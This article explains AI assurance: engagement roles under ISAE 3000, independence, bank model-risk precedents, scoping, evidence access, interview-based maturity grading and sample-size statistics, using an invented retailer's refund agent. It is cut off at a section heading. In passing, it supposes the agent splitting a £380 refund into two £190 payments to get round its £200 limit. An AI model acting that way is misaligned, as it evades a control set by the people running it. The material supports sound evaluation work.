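# AI assurance as a professional service: evaluation, documentation, risk controls and governance roles

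## What AI assurance is and how it differs from building AI

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. The person or firm doing this work, called the assessor, uses evidence to judge the system against stated criteria, for people who must rely on it and cannot easily check it themselves. The assessor may examine a single model, a product that contains one, or the way an organisation governs its use of AI. The terms "measuring, evaluating and communicating" come from *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), a guide from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

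In a hypothetical example, an online retailer's customer-service agent runs on a model bought from a vendor. The agent handles 40,000 conversations a month and can issue refunds of up to £200 without a person's approval. The retailer claims that the agent grants an improper refund in fewer than 1 in 200 conversations. Even if that is true, the agent could make nearly 200 improper refunds a month, worth at most about £40,000. An insurer that covers the retailer against refund fraud would want to know who counted the improper refunds and whether they had a reason to undercount. The retailer's board would ask whether the figure still holds after the vendor updates the model. A customer probably cares more about the refunds that the agent wrongly refuses, which the claim doesn't cover.

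*The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), divides the difficulty of establishing trust in an AI system into two problems. The first is finding out reliably whether the system deserves trust, and the second is communicating the finding to outsiders in a form they can use. People can trust a bad system or distrust a good one, and both mistakes can do harm. Assurance aims for what CDEI calls justified trust, where people trust a system based on reliable evidence that it deserves it.

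AI assurance draws on two older traditions, accounting and safety engineering. Accountants have spent about two centuries working out how an outsider can vouch for a company's figures. The word "assurance" comes from accounting and was later adopted in cyber security and quality management. Safety engineers, in fields such as aviation and medicine, assess whether equipment will hurt someone. They often write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe for a given use. CDEI notes that some of the older fields test performance directly, while others review processes or make sure that an accountable person has thought about the right issues in time. AI assurance has inherited all of these practices, which is one reason people disagree about what it is.

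### The parts of an assurance engagement

Accountants have the most exact definitions of assurance. These are in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial statements, and in the general framework published with it.

Every engagement needs three separate parties. The responsible party, here the retailer, answers for what is being examined. The assessor, whom the IAASB calls the practitioner, gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion. The intended users base decisions on that conclusion. The retailer may be one of the users but not the only one, and the assessor cannot be the responsible party or a user. The retailer's board can count as a user even though it is part of the same company, because the IAASB allows senior management to commission assurance on work that lower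 managers run.

Accountants distinguish two types of engagement by who does the measuring. If the retailer counts its own improper refunds and the assessor checks the count, it is an attestation engagement. If the assessor does the counting, it is a direct engagement, even if the retailer signs the figure afterwards.

The criteria are the benchmarks for the measurement, and the IAASB says they should be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. As worded, "improper refund" is not reliable. One assessor might count every refund outside the written returns policy and another only those that a supervisor would have refused, so the same agent could pass on one reading and fail on the other. The IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one firm might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases within three months. The retailer's claim also raises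 a completeness problem, because an agent that refused every refund would satisfy it. That might not matter to an insurer, but criteria meant for customers would have to count wrongful refusals as well.

Evidence has to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. The assessor then reports in writing whether the claim is free from material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to change a user's decision.

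Accountants give that conclusion at one of two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the assessor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, and gives a positive opinion that the retailer's figure is fairly stated. For limited assurance, the assessor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything came up that suggests the figure is materially wrong. Neither definition contains a percentage, and limited assurance covers a wide band, from a boost to users' confidence that is "clearly more than inconsequential" up to just short of reasonable assurance. Two limited-assurance reports on the refund agent could therefore rest on very different amounts of work, and a reader could not tell this from the label alone.

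Criteria that are too vague for reasonable assurance are also too vague for limited assurance, the lower level. An assessor who sets out to give reasonable assurance and cannot find the evidence may not relabel the job as limited. The assessor can only qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw.

Two related services fall outside the definition. In an agreed-upon-procedures engagement, the accountant carries out tests the client has agreed to and reports the findings without drawing a conclusion. In a consulting engagement, the consultant gives advice, generally for the client's use alone. The IAASB tells accountants not to use the words "assurance", "audit" or "review" inappropriately in reports on such work. A security consultant who spends a week attacking the refund agent and lists the tricks that worked has done useful work but has not given assurance under these definitions.

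### Who counts as independent

Practitioners also sort assurance by who performs it. First-party work comes from the organisation that makes or runs the system, second-party work from its customer, and third-party work from an outsider independent of both. The retailer does second-party work when it tests the vendor's model before buying it, and first-party work when it tests the finished refund agent.

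DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the British government's plan for the market, counts work by developers, deployers and outside firms as assurance. The IAASB would not accept the retailer's engineers as assessors of their own agent, because the responsible party cannot be the assessor. The meaning of "third party" also varies. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses it for anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which would include the retailer's internal auditors. An insurer that reads "third-party assured" on a brochure should ask which meaning the seller intended.

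### The quarrel over "audit" and "assurance"

DSIT takes the broadest view. Its 2024 guide lists risk assessments, impact assessments, bias audits, compliance audits, conformity assessment and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a specification) as assurance techniques. Auditing is therefore one technique among many, and the 2025 roadmap treats it as one specialism within a wider profession. But the 2024 guide also says, much more strictly, that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". This is hard to reconcile with the broad list, because an open-ended assessment of social risks often has no standard to measure against. CDEI gave a partial answer in 2021, which was that even where nobody can measure a future harm, an assessor can check whether the organisation followed a standard process for anticipating it and put the promised mitigations in place.

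Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, who propose interviews and rubrics for assessors, distinguish assurance from auditing. They use "audit" to mean an examination of a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, to find failures to comply. They use "assurance" to mean an assessment of both the development process and the outcomes throughout the system's life, in which the assessor works constructively with the people involved to reduce risks. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for the wider activity, and say they chose "assurance" partly because it suggests something proactive and potentially voluntary.

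The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) treats an audit as one kind of assurance engagement, and an assessor may examine systems, processes and behaviour as well as results. This is hard to reconcile with the distinction between audit and assurance that is said to come from business accounting. Assurance differs from other services because a separate party gives a conclusion that someone else will rely on.

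Under the constructive version, an assessor might spend six months helping the retailer repair the refund agent and then report on whether it worked. That assessor would be judging their own work, and accountants would call the repair stage consulting. Kim and colleagues have a point on timing, since faults are usually cheaper to fix early and a verdict after launch comes too late for anyone the system has already harmed. A retailer may well want both services, but it would do better to buy them from different people.

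The terminology of AI assurance is not settled. At the first AI assurance conference held by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute said that the term has no fixed definition. Tim McGarr of the British Standards Institution said that his organisation typically prefers "conformity assessment", which it divides into testing for products and certification for organisations (ICAEW, *What is AI assurance in practice?*, 2025). The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance practice as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

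BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* argues that ISAE 3000 already supplies the structure and the roles, and that the field lacks the right content for them. BABL AI sells AI audits, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion fits the refund example. The parties and the form of the report are easy to carry over, but defining an improper refund is hard. Compact's *AI assurance strategies for black box models* reports that the lack of a clear standard for AI audits makes some auditors hesitant to take the work.

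### Building the agent and checking it

The retailer's engineers also test the refund agent, and probably run more tests than any assessor will, but their aim is to improve it. When a test conversation ends in an improper refund, they rewrite the model's instructions or restrict the refund tool, then test again. An assessor checks whether a particular claim about a particular version is true, and must not change the agent during the assessment.

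The two jobs also need different data. Engineers reuse the same test conversations to choose between versions, which makes the chosen version look better than it is, even when nobody cheats. Suppose they try 20 versions on the same 500 saved conversations, and every version actually grants an improper refund in 1 conversation in 100, twice the claimed ceiling. Any single version has about a 12% chance of showing two or fewer improper refunds, which would appear to meet the claim. If the versions' errors were independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 would look that good is 1 − 0.877²⁰, or about 93%. Real versions share many of their errors, so the true chance would be lower, but choosing the best score still biases the result in the agent's favour.

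An assessor avoids the problem by using conversations that played no part in development. American bank regulators made a similar point in the Federal Reserve and Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC)'s *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). They wrote that testing a model on data that developers set aside is an important part of development, but no substitute for back-testing, which compares the model's forecasts with what happened in a period that the developers did not use.

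The two jobs also have different incentives. The engineers want to ship the agent, and the managers who use it may do little to check them. The Federal Reserve and OCC observed that users are less likely to challenge a model when its errors favour them. For example, a customer-service manager has little reason to complain about an agent's generous refunds if they raise the manager's satisfaction scores. The assessor should have no stake in the result, although in practice the responsible party often hires the assessor, which creates another conflict of interest.

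Engineers develop an agent until it is good enough to release or the budget runs out, then start again with the next version. In assurance, an assessor works until the evidence supports a conclusion, favorable or not. If the assessor establishes that the true rate is 1 in 120, the assessor is nearly finished, but the engineers have more work to do. The engineers deliver a working agent with its documentation, while the assessor delivers a report that states a conclusion and the basis for it.

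The retailer remains responsible for the agent and the claim, while the assessor is solely responsible for the conclusion, even where it relies on a hired specialist's work. Hiring an assessor does not excuse the retailer from testing. In its related standard on reports about service providers' controls, the IAASB warns that the auditor's work does not replace the provider's own basis for its statement.

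An assessor should consider the developer's results, and can rerun a sample of the tests, check how the engineers labelled the borderline refunds, and ask which versions they discarded. But the results still need to be examined against agreed criteria by a separate person who will answer to the insurer for the verdict. The Federal Reserve and OCC say a developer is "an important source of information" but cannot serve as the objective or sole source for judging a model's quality. The vendor's published tests are even less adequate, because they cannot show how a model behaves with this retailer's returns policy and customers. Szpruch called the evaluations in OpenAI's system cards, the documents it publishes about its models, useful first steps but very generic.

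Building AI and assuring it both need people who can design a test, draw a sample, read logs and recognise how models fail, so a good engineer could do much of an assessor's technical work. But the IAASB treats "assurance skills and techniques" as a separate competence: planning an engagement, gathering and weighing evidence, and reporting on it. An assessor with those skills who does not understand language models can bring in an expert, provided the assessor understands enough of the expert's work to take responsibility for the conclusion.

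### Banks and "effective challenge"

Banks had the same division of labour between building and checking models long before anyone sold AI assurance. They use statistical models to approve loans, value trades and decide how much capital to hold, and the OCC issued guidance on validating them in 2000. The fuller guidance of 2011, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, covered both flawed models and sound models used for the wrong purpose. It applied to models banks bought as well as those they built themselves.

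Its guiding principle was "effective challenge": critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. The regulators said this depends on incentives, competence and influence. Incentives are better when the challengers are separate from the developers and their pay depends on the quality of their reviews. Competence includes knowledge of the business as well as the mathematics. Influence, perhaps the easiest of the three to overlook, means enough authority or standing to get the bank to act. Even a brilliant validator does not provide effective challenge if nobody acts on their memos. As a practical sign of influence, the regulators suggested a record of actual cases in which the bank changed a model, or its use of one, because of validation.

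Validators examined whether the model's design made sense. They also monitored the model in use, including how often staff overrode its output, since frequent overrides often mean the model needs revision. Finally, they compared its output with real outcomes. For example, a bank that forecasts its range of trading losses can count how often actual losses exceed the forecast. All three tasks also apply to the refund agent, where a supervisor who reverses a refund is overriding the model.

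In the terms used above, this is mostly first-party work, since validators are often the bank's own staff. The regulators accepted this. They wrote that independence "is not an end in itself" and should be judged by actions and outcomes, and they let developers do some of the validation if an independent party reviewed it critically. The precedent suggests that an organisation can build serious checking into its own structure, but this checking is less useful to outsiders. An insurer, for example, cannot see whether a bank's internal validators have any influence and receives no signed conclusion from them.

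On 17 April 2026 the two agencies, together with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by people with expertise, sufficient independence and the standing to bring about change, but it is less strict in many other ways. The agencies expect it to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The 2011 guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year, but the new guidance lets the frequency vary. Under the new guidance, the quality of validation also depends on how rigorous the review is rather than on how the bank is organised.

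The agencies accept that a bank may never see the code or data behind a model it buys from a vendor. They still consider it sound practice for the bank to learn how the model works and performs, and to keep checking it against outcomes. The retailer is in a similar position with its bought model, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that ran the same refund agent would have to work out its controls under its general risk management. KPMG's *Model risk management* (2026) notes that the agencies plan to issue a request for information on AI models, including generative and agentic AI.

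## How an assurance engagement runs, from scope to report

### Accepting the client

The assessor first decides whether to accept the engagement, with little more information than a conversation with the retailer, a description of the refund agent, the wording of the claim and some idea of who will read the report. The IAASB allows an assessor to accept only if nothing suggests a problem with independence and the team as a whole is competent to do the work. The job must also have a rational purpose, criteria that the report's readers will be able to see, and evidence that the assessor can expect to obtain. If one of these is missing and the client won't supply it, the assessor has to decline, unless a law compels the work.

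The skills an assurance team needs depend on the claim being assessed. Practitioners told the Ada Lovelace Institute that assurance needs technical, legal and risk-management knowledge, and that a single person is unlikely to have all three in depth. For the refund agent, someone has to read logs and run tests, and someone else probably has to know consumer law. Even minor earlier work for the client can compromise an assessor's independence. An assessor who tidied the retailer's logs last spring to get them ready for an audit would now be relying on data they had prepared.

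The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in Britain, audits organisations' AI systems free of charge, mostly by consent, though it can compel an audit. It selects organisations by risk, using complaints, reported breaches and press coverage, and also considers volunteers. The ICO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Scoping Questionnaire* has nine questions, including what personal data the system handles, how the data flows through it, whether it makes automated decisions and which suppliers are involved. The answers help the ICO decide what kind of engagement to offer, if any. A commercial assessor needs many of the same facts before quoting a price, and a common mistake is to quote before checking whether the organisation has kept the necessary logs.

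### Fixing the scope and criteria

The assessor and client then agree on what the assessor will examine and which criteria to use, and record both in an engagement letter. ICO auditors bring a draft of the letter to the introductory meeting, use it as the agenda, and issue the formal version within a few days. They choose from 13 areas, including governance, security, statistical accuracy, bias and human review. A useful letter for the refund agent would specify the model version, the months covered, the channels customers use to reach the agent, and the definition of an improper refund.

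A report can be accurate but misleading if its scope leaves something out. Suppose, with invented figures, that the retailer's agent handles 30,000 conversations a month on the website and 10,000 in a messaging app, where customers can send photographs of damaged goods. On the website it grants 60 improper refunds a month, or 1 in 500 conversations. In the app, where it often accepts doctored photographs, it grants 240, or about 1 in 42. A report covering only the website would appear to support the retailer's claim of fewer than 1 in 200, but the claim is false because the rate across both channels is 300 in 40,000, or about 1 in 133.

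If the engagement letter covers only "the website assistant", a competent and honest assessor will find a rate of 1 in 500 and report that the claim holds. The whole report could be accurate, but an insurer who read only the conclusion would price the risk without knowing that 80% of the improper refunds were outside the assessment's scope. The app could have been left out unintentionally, perhaps because it belongs to another department or launched after the first meeting.

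Before signing, the assessor can guard against it by asking for the total refunds the agent issued through every channel and calculating what share the proposed scope covers. If the retailer insists on covering only the website, the assessor can decline the engagement or state the exclusion in the same sentence as the conclusion, where a hurried reader will see it.

New York City may have made a similar mistake in its 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) says that the law's scope appears too narrow to have meaningfully changed employers' behaviour. Some of the practitioners whom the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed had a related complaint, that technical standards make an assessor's task clearer but can also limit it. For example, an assessor who works down a checklist might never ask about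 photographs.

An engagement can also go wrong by examining the vendor's model instead of the retailer's whole application. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The Singapore-based foundation points out that an application has more places to fail than a model because it connects the model to existing data, processes and systems. For example, the refund agent's model might reason correctly from a wrong delivery date in the order database.

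Clients sometimes try to change the scope late. Suppose the letter covers both the website and the app, the app's results look bad in the third week, and the retailer asks the assessor to limit the report to the website. Under the IAASB's rules, the assessor may not agree without a reasonable justification and, even if the change is justified, may not disregard evidence already obtained.

### Agreeing access

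It is best to agree on access to information before the work starts, while the assessor can still decline the job. DSIT lists five kinds of information that an assessor may need: the system's requirements and intended limits, its inputs and outputs, the algorithm and its parameters, the arrangements for monitoring and changing it, and documents about how the organisation manages it. Some services require "white box" access to the model's inner workings, while others require only documents.

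For the refund claim, the assessor would need the agent's conversations, including those in which it refused a refund, and the order records that show whether each refund was proper. The assessor should draw the sample, because a client who picks the conversations can pick good ones. The assessor would also need the payments ledger to check the agent's refund log, which may omit some refunds. A test copy of the agent should have the same model version, instructions and refund tool as the live one. White-box access would add little to a claim about how often the agent does something, and the retailer probably couldn't grant it because the model belongs to the vendor.

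The assessor also needs time to talk to staff. Engineers know which faults they patched in a hurry, and the supervisors who reverse refunds may know about failures that don't appear in any log.

Clients hold information back for several reasons. DSIT mentions commercial confidentiality, pressure to release products, and ignorance of the system's risks. Some clients fear they will weaken their own security by handing over more than the assessor needs, which is a fair concern if nobody has told them what that is. Others never kept the records in a form they could share. Sharing is also harder for the retailer because its conversations contain customers' names, addresses and purchases, and its contract with the vendor may restrict what it can show to outsiders.

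Technical arrangements can help with some of this. The assessor might query the conversations inside a secure environment that the client controls, without taking copies away. The UK's AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted such secure enclaves for evaluating AI models. DSIT also plans to have a consortium map the information each type of assurance service requires, as a basis for guidelines on what clients should expect. Neither measure helps much when a client does not want to give the assessor access.

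An assessor's response to a refusal to share evidence should depend on when it comes. If the retailer's proposed terms rule out access to the app's conversations, and the assessor expects this to make any conclusion impossible, the IAASB says the assessor should decline the job. If the retailer agrees to share the conversations and then fails to, the assessor can no longer give an unqualified conclusion.

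### Collecting documents and interviewing staff

Assessors usually ask for documents before they talk to anyone, so that they can prepare questions. The ICO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Documentation and Evidence Request Index* lists what its auditors may request, including system specifications, change logs, supplier contracts, meeting minutes, test plans and results, and reports on how well human review works. A client can respond to such a long list with hundreds of policies but very few records of what anyone did.

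*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, the Carnegie Mellon work described earlier, sets out an unusually complete public procedure for the rest of the engagement. In Kim and colleagues' procedure, the assessor first identifies who fills each of six roles, and one person may fill several. The right-hand column below shows how the roles apply to the invented retailer.

| Role | What people in it do | Refund agent |
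|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Set goals and high-level policy | Head of customer service |
| Designers | Turn a business need into a technical problem and plan how people will use the system | Product manager |
| Developers | Prepare data and build models | The vendor's engineers and the retailer's own |
| Deployers | Test, pilot and integrate the system | Testing and integration staff |
| End-users | Use the system's output in their work | Supervisors who take over difficult conversations |
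| Impacted communities | Live with the effects, or speak for those who do | Customers and consumer groups |

The assessor interviews these people about seven stages in the system's life. Value proposition covers what problem the system should solve and whether AI improves on current practice. Problem formulation turns the business need into technical choices. Then come data collection and processing, statistical modelling, testing and validation, deployment, and monitoring. (An appendix separates data collection from data processing, which makes eight stages, and the interview questions and final report combine them into five groups.)

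A responsibility assignment matrix lists the six roles against the five groups of stages, and each cell records how much responsibility a role had in that group. Kim and colleagues leave the cells blank because the answers vary by system, though they expect some pairings, such as developers and statistical modelling, to involve heavy responsibility in almost every system. The assessor uses the matrix to decide where to question each person in more detail. At the retailer, the assessor might focus on monitoring after the vendor updates the model, since the head of customer service may think the engineers do it while the engineers think the vendor does.

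Assessors ask every interviewee some general questions about each stage, such as what they were responsible for, what tools they used to do it, and who should own the main decisions. They then ask role-specific questions, such as asking leaders what would cause them to shut the system down and deployers how they know when to go back to an earlier version of the model. People affected by the system get simpler questions that do not require knowledge of the stages, mainly how the system could affect them and how they can give their views on it.

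Interviews are less useful when staff describe the written procedure rather than what they do, and the assessor doesn't ask further. In ICO audits, the organisation being audited draws up the interview schedule in consultation with the auditors, which is practical but gives it some influence over whom they meet. The auditors also try to watch processes in use, over a shared screen or on site. For reasonable assurance, the IAASB does not let an assessor rely on staff's word alone that a relevant control exists. It also requires more work wherever two sources of evidence disagree. If a supervisor says she reverses five refunds a day and the log shows none, the assessor has to find out why.

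Assessors who want to check a claim about how a system behaves also run their own tests on it. Kim and colleagues do not include a separate step for this. Their assessor collects the data, source code, models and documentation, and judges the system's outcomes from these and from the experimental results. That could be enough to answer a question about how a team worked, but for the refund claim the assessor would be relying on the retailer's own experiments.

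### Rating the findings

The assessor now has to turn notes, files and test results into a judgement. Kim and colleagues use a maturity matrix, a rubric that describes weak and strong practice for 41 subcategories across the life of the system. The assessor rates each subcategory twice, once for the process the team followed, based on interviews, and once for the outcome, based on artefacts. Each of the 82 ratings is Lagging, Basic, Intermediate or Industry-Leading.

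One subcategory covers how an organisation responds when its system does harm. An organisation is Lagging on outcomes if it cannot respond or turn the model off. It reaches Basic with some safeguards and a procedure for restoring an earlier version, even if nobody has tested the procedure or assigned roles. Intermediate requires automated alerts, defined roles and a tested procedure, and Industry-Leading adds real-time monitoring and logs of incidents and decisions. A retailer with a written but untested plan for switching off the refund agent would therefore get Basic.

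The weakest rating in each group of stages sets the grade for that group.

| Weakest finding in the group | Grade |
|---|---|
| Lack of access prevents the assessor from rating something | 1: inadequate access to perform the evaluation |
| At least one Lagging rating | 2: adequate access, but baseline expectations not met |
| At least one Basic rating, none lower | 3: baseline met, but no evidence of best practice |
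| Every rating Intermediate or higher | 4: best practice and state-of-the-art standards met |

The overall grade is the lowest of the five group grades, so the retailer's one untested plan capped its overall grade at 3.

Under this rule, a client gains nothing by hiding its worst records, because missing access brings the lowest grade, and a team cannot make up for ignoring potential harms with excellent data cleaning. But the overall grade is a coarse summary. A single Lagging rating pulls a system down to 2, whether it is for poor record-keeping or for having no way to stop the model. The top grade is also easier to reach than its wording suggests, since a system can meet "state-of-the-art industry standards" with Intermediate ratings throughout. The 82 separate ratings, which the report prints, are more informative.

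The ratings depend on words such as "some", "most" and "sufficient". For example, a team earns the top process rating on risks by considering a "sufficient number" of potential harms. Two careful assessors could easily disagree about whether the retailer had considered enough, and some of the experts who reviewed the framework expected assessors' judgements to vary.

### Correcting the draft and writing the report

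The client should have the chance to correct factual mistakes before the report is final. ICO auditors raise concerns at the end of each day so that staff can look for further evidence while the team is still there. They hold a closing meeting and typically send a draft report within 10 to 15 working days. The regulator has the final say over the report's content, but the organisation accepts, partly accepts or rejects each recommendation. It then completes an action plan covering how it will make the changes, when, and who will do it.

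This stage can turn into a negotiation. The retailer might show that a supervisor approved 12 of the refunds counted as improper. That is a factual correction, and the assessor should check it and change the count. But a request to replace "did not meet" with "is working towards" is an attempt to change the conclusion. It helps if the assessor has kept a record linking each finding to its evidence.

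Near the end, the assessor also asks the retailer to confirm in writing that it has provided all the relevant information it knows about. The IAASB requires this confirmation, which must be dated no later than the report. Signing it makes a senior person think about what they are confirming, though it does not show that the retailer told the truth. If nobody will sign, the assessor has to reconsider how far to trust the retailer's other statements.

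The IAASB sets out 15 elements of an assurance report, a few of which apply only in some circumstances. The title must show that the report comes from an independent assessor. The report names the addressee, the level of assurance, the claim, the criteria and any significant limits on measuring the claim against them. It includes a warning if the criteria were designed for a special purpose. It also separates the client's responsibilities from the assessor's, and identifies the professional, quality-control and ethical rules that the assessor followed. It then gives a summary of the work, the conclusion, a signature, a date and the assessor's location. The assessor may include recommendations but must keep them clearly separate from the conclusion. A limited-assurance report must state that it gives substantially less assurance than a reasonable-assurance report would.

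Kim and colleagues borrow much of this layout. Their template includes a statement of purpose, a scope section listing every interviewee and artefact, an opinion with the overall and group grades, the basis for that opinion, and recommendations. The wording of the recommendations comes from the next level up in the maturity matrix, so the retailer with the untested plan would be advised to test it and assign roles.

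In the template for the ICO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Protection Audit Report*, auditors record their findings for each area in scope: the control they expected, how the organisation fell short, what it should do, and whether the priority is urgent, high, medium or low. The report carries a disclaimer that it covers only matters that came to the auditors' attention and should not be compared with other ICO reports, because the auditors tailor the scope each time. The public sees only an executive summary. The regulator admits that an inspection of three to five days cannot be conclusive for a system that processes a lot of personal data.

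With the invented figures above, an assessor who kept both channels in scope would have to report that the retailer's claim is wrong. The assessor could still recommend a fix, such as sending every refund based on a photograph to a supervisor, but that would not change the conclusion about the months already examined.

### Following up

The report describes a system as of a certain date. The IAASB does not require an assessor to do further checks after that date, but an assessor who later learns of a fact that might have changed the report must respond to it. If the vendor replaces the model a week after the assessor signs, the report may still be correct about the old version but of little use to the insurer. The parties can deal with this by agreeing in the engagement letter which changes will require a new assessment.

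Follow-up starts from the client's action plan. Kim and colleagues want the assessor to return at several points in the system's life, ideally after each stage, and check whether the client has carried out the earlier recommendations. Where it hasn't, the assessor should find out what prevented it and revise the advice.

### How the Carnegie Mellon framework fared in trials

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. One was a tool that a private firm had built to tag business documents for later processing. The firm had shut the tool down by the time the researchers interviewed four employees. The other system, still in testing, was designed to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. There they interviewed seven people, three of them end-users. Interviews lasted one to two hours.

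At the private firm, the push for AI came from the top. A leader there described the business's "aggressiveness" in wanting to show it was doing something with AI, and there was little evidence that the project was technically feasible. The team had not properly consulted the people whose work the tool was meant to support, and one designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The intended users responded poorly to it in testing, and the firm never deployed it. An assessor who asked at the start who wanted the tool might have saved the firm most of the cost.

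Both organisations had lost knowledge through staff turnover. The leader interviewed about the tagging tool had joined later to deal with modelling difficulties and had no part in the decision to build it. Three successive teams had worked on the housing system. One of its end-users found it hard to answer questions about work done long before. This end-user also wanted concrete information about how the system affected people seeking housing, which nobody could provide, and doubted that those people would understand the interview questions. The researchers did not interview anyone seeking housing, so they did not test the role of impacted communities.

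After a short presentation of the framework, they also interviewed six experts: three from financial services, two from a car manufacturer and one from a non-profit. Most thought the framework sound and easy to learn. One found it too high-level, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. Three suggested changes for companies that use a model from an outside supplier, such as adding "integrators" as a role or replacing some stages. Such changes would matter for the refund agent, because the retailer's staff cannot answer questions about how the vendor trained its model.

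This is modest evidence. Both trials were retrospective, and the researchers drafted the maturity matrix partly from what they had heard at the private firm before applying it there, so that trial was not an independent test. More seriously, they collected no data, performance results or documentation from either system. They therefore did not test the half of the framework that rates outcomes, and on a strict reading of the framework's rules both systems would have received a 1 for inadequate access. The researchers found the experts through their professional networks and industry contacts. Part of the funding came from a Carnegie Mellon centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance. Kim and colleagues call their findings exploratory and say that a proper test would follow organisations over time and compare them with others that do not use the framework.

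The interviews show that an outsider with a good list of questions can uncover problems in a few hours, at least when people are willing to talk. But companies may not let the outsider in. One expert, a lawyer at the car manufacturer, could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, since internal teams know the business and the system better. Kim and colleagues accept that companies currently lack the incentive to do so. They suggest that companies with little money to spend get a single early assessment, at the value-proposition stage, when stopping a bad project is still cheap.

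## Testing the system against a claim

The retailer's claim is about how often the refund agent gives improper refunds, so the assessor has to look at conversations and count those refunds. Interviews can establish who was responsible for the agent, but not how often it goes wrong. All figures for the agent below are invented.

### Turning the claim into a test

The assessor first defines the failure precisely enough that two people applying the definition separately could reach the same answer. "Improper refund" might become "a refund that the written returns policy did not allow, given the order records at the time". That still leaves some cases open. If the agent splits a £380 refund into two payments of £190, it gets round the £200 limit, even though the customer may have been entitled to the money. The assessor should settle such cases before seeing any results, because the results will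 show which answer helps the client.

The denominator also matters, because the retailer's claim counts all conversations, including those about delivery times and forgotten passwords. Suppose the agent issues a refund in 4,000 of its 40,000 monthly conversations and gets 160 of those refunds wrong. The error rate would be 4% per refund but only 0.4% across all conversations. An insurer would probably rather know the rate per refund.

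Next the assessor chooses the population, the full set of cases the claim is about, and draws a random sample from it. Here the population is every conversation in every channel over the agreed months. Logged conversations show what the agent did, which makes them better evidence for a claim about live performance, but a new version has no logs before launch. Fresh test conversations, run on a copy of the agent, show what the current version would do, including in situations that haven't come up yet.

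Someone then scores each conversation, and the assessor reports the result with its uncertainty.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose the agent's true rate of improper refunds were exactly 0.5%, the limit stated in the claim. A randomly chosen conversation would have a 99.5% chance of containing no improper refund, and the chance that n conversations all contain none would be 0.995ⁿ. The assessor wants this chance to be 5% or less, so that an agent at the limit would rarely pass the test. Solving 0.995ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(0.995) ≈ 597.7, so the assessor needs 598 conversations. If none of them contains an improper refund, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5%.

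Suppose the assessor tests 1,000 conversations and finds two improper refunds. The observed rate is 0.2%, less than half the 0.5% ceiling, but an agent with a true rate of 0.5% would do this well or better about 12% of the time. The one-sided 95% upper bound, which is the true rate at which a result this good or better would occur only 5% of the time, is about 0.63%. Since that is above 0.5%, the test does not support the claim, though it doesn't show that the claim is false either.

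| Conversations tested | Improper refunds found | 95% upper bound on the true rate | Supports "below 0.5%"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% | No |
| 200 | 0 | 1.5% | No |
| 598 | 0 | just under 0.50% | Yes |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.63% | No |
| 1,260 | 2 | just under 0.50% | Yes |
| 3,000 | 8 | 0.48% | Yes |

The assessor should fix the sample size in advance, because an assessor who keeps adding conversations until the bound falls below 0.5% will pass too many bad agents. A plan that allows no failures needs fewer conversations but rejects many good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.2% would get through 598 conversations without a failure only about 30% of the time. If the assessor tests 3,000 conversations and allows eight failures, the same agent passes about 85% of the time, while an agent at the 0.5% ceiling still passes less than 5% of the time.

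If the payments ledger is complete, the assessor can use it to test the claim with a smaller sample. An improper refund can occur only in a conversation where the agent issued a refund, so the assessor can sample from those 4,000 conversations alone. The claimed ceiling of 0.5% of all conversations is 5% of this group, and a sample of 59 conversations with no improper refunds is enough to support it.

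Published recommendations for sample size tend to be much lower. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singaporean government agency, publishes voluntary guidelines called the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). They recommend, as good practice, at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Samples of this size can expose common faults, but even 200 prompts with no failures would still be consistent with a failure rate three times the retailer's ceiling.

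IMDA also repeats a mistaken figure from a guest article in AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). According to the article, a tester needs about 10,000 prompts to catch a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence. The formula above gives about 92,100. With 10,000 prompts, the tester would have only about a 63% chance of seeing at least one such failure.

### Why the tests must resemble real use

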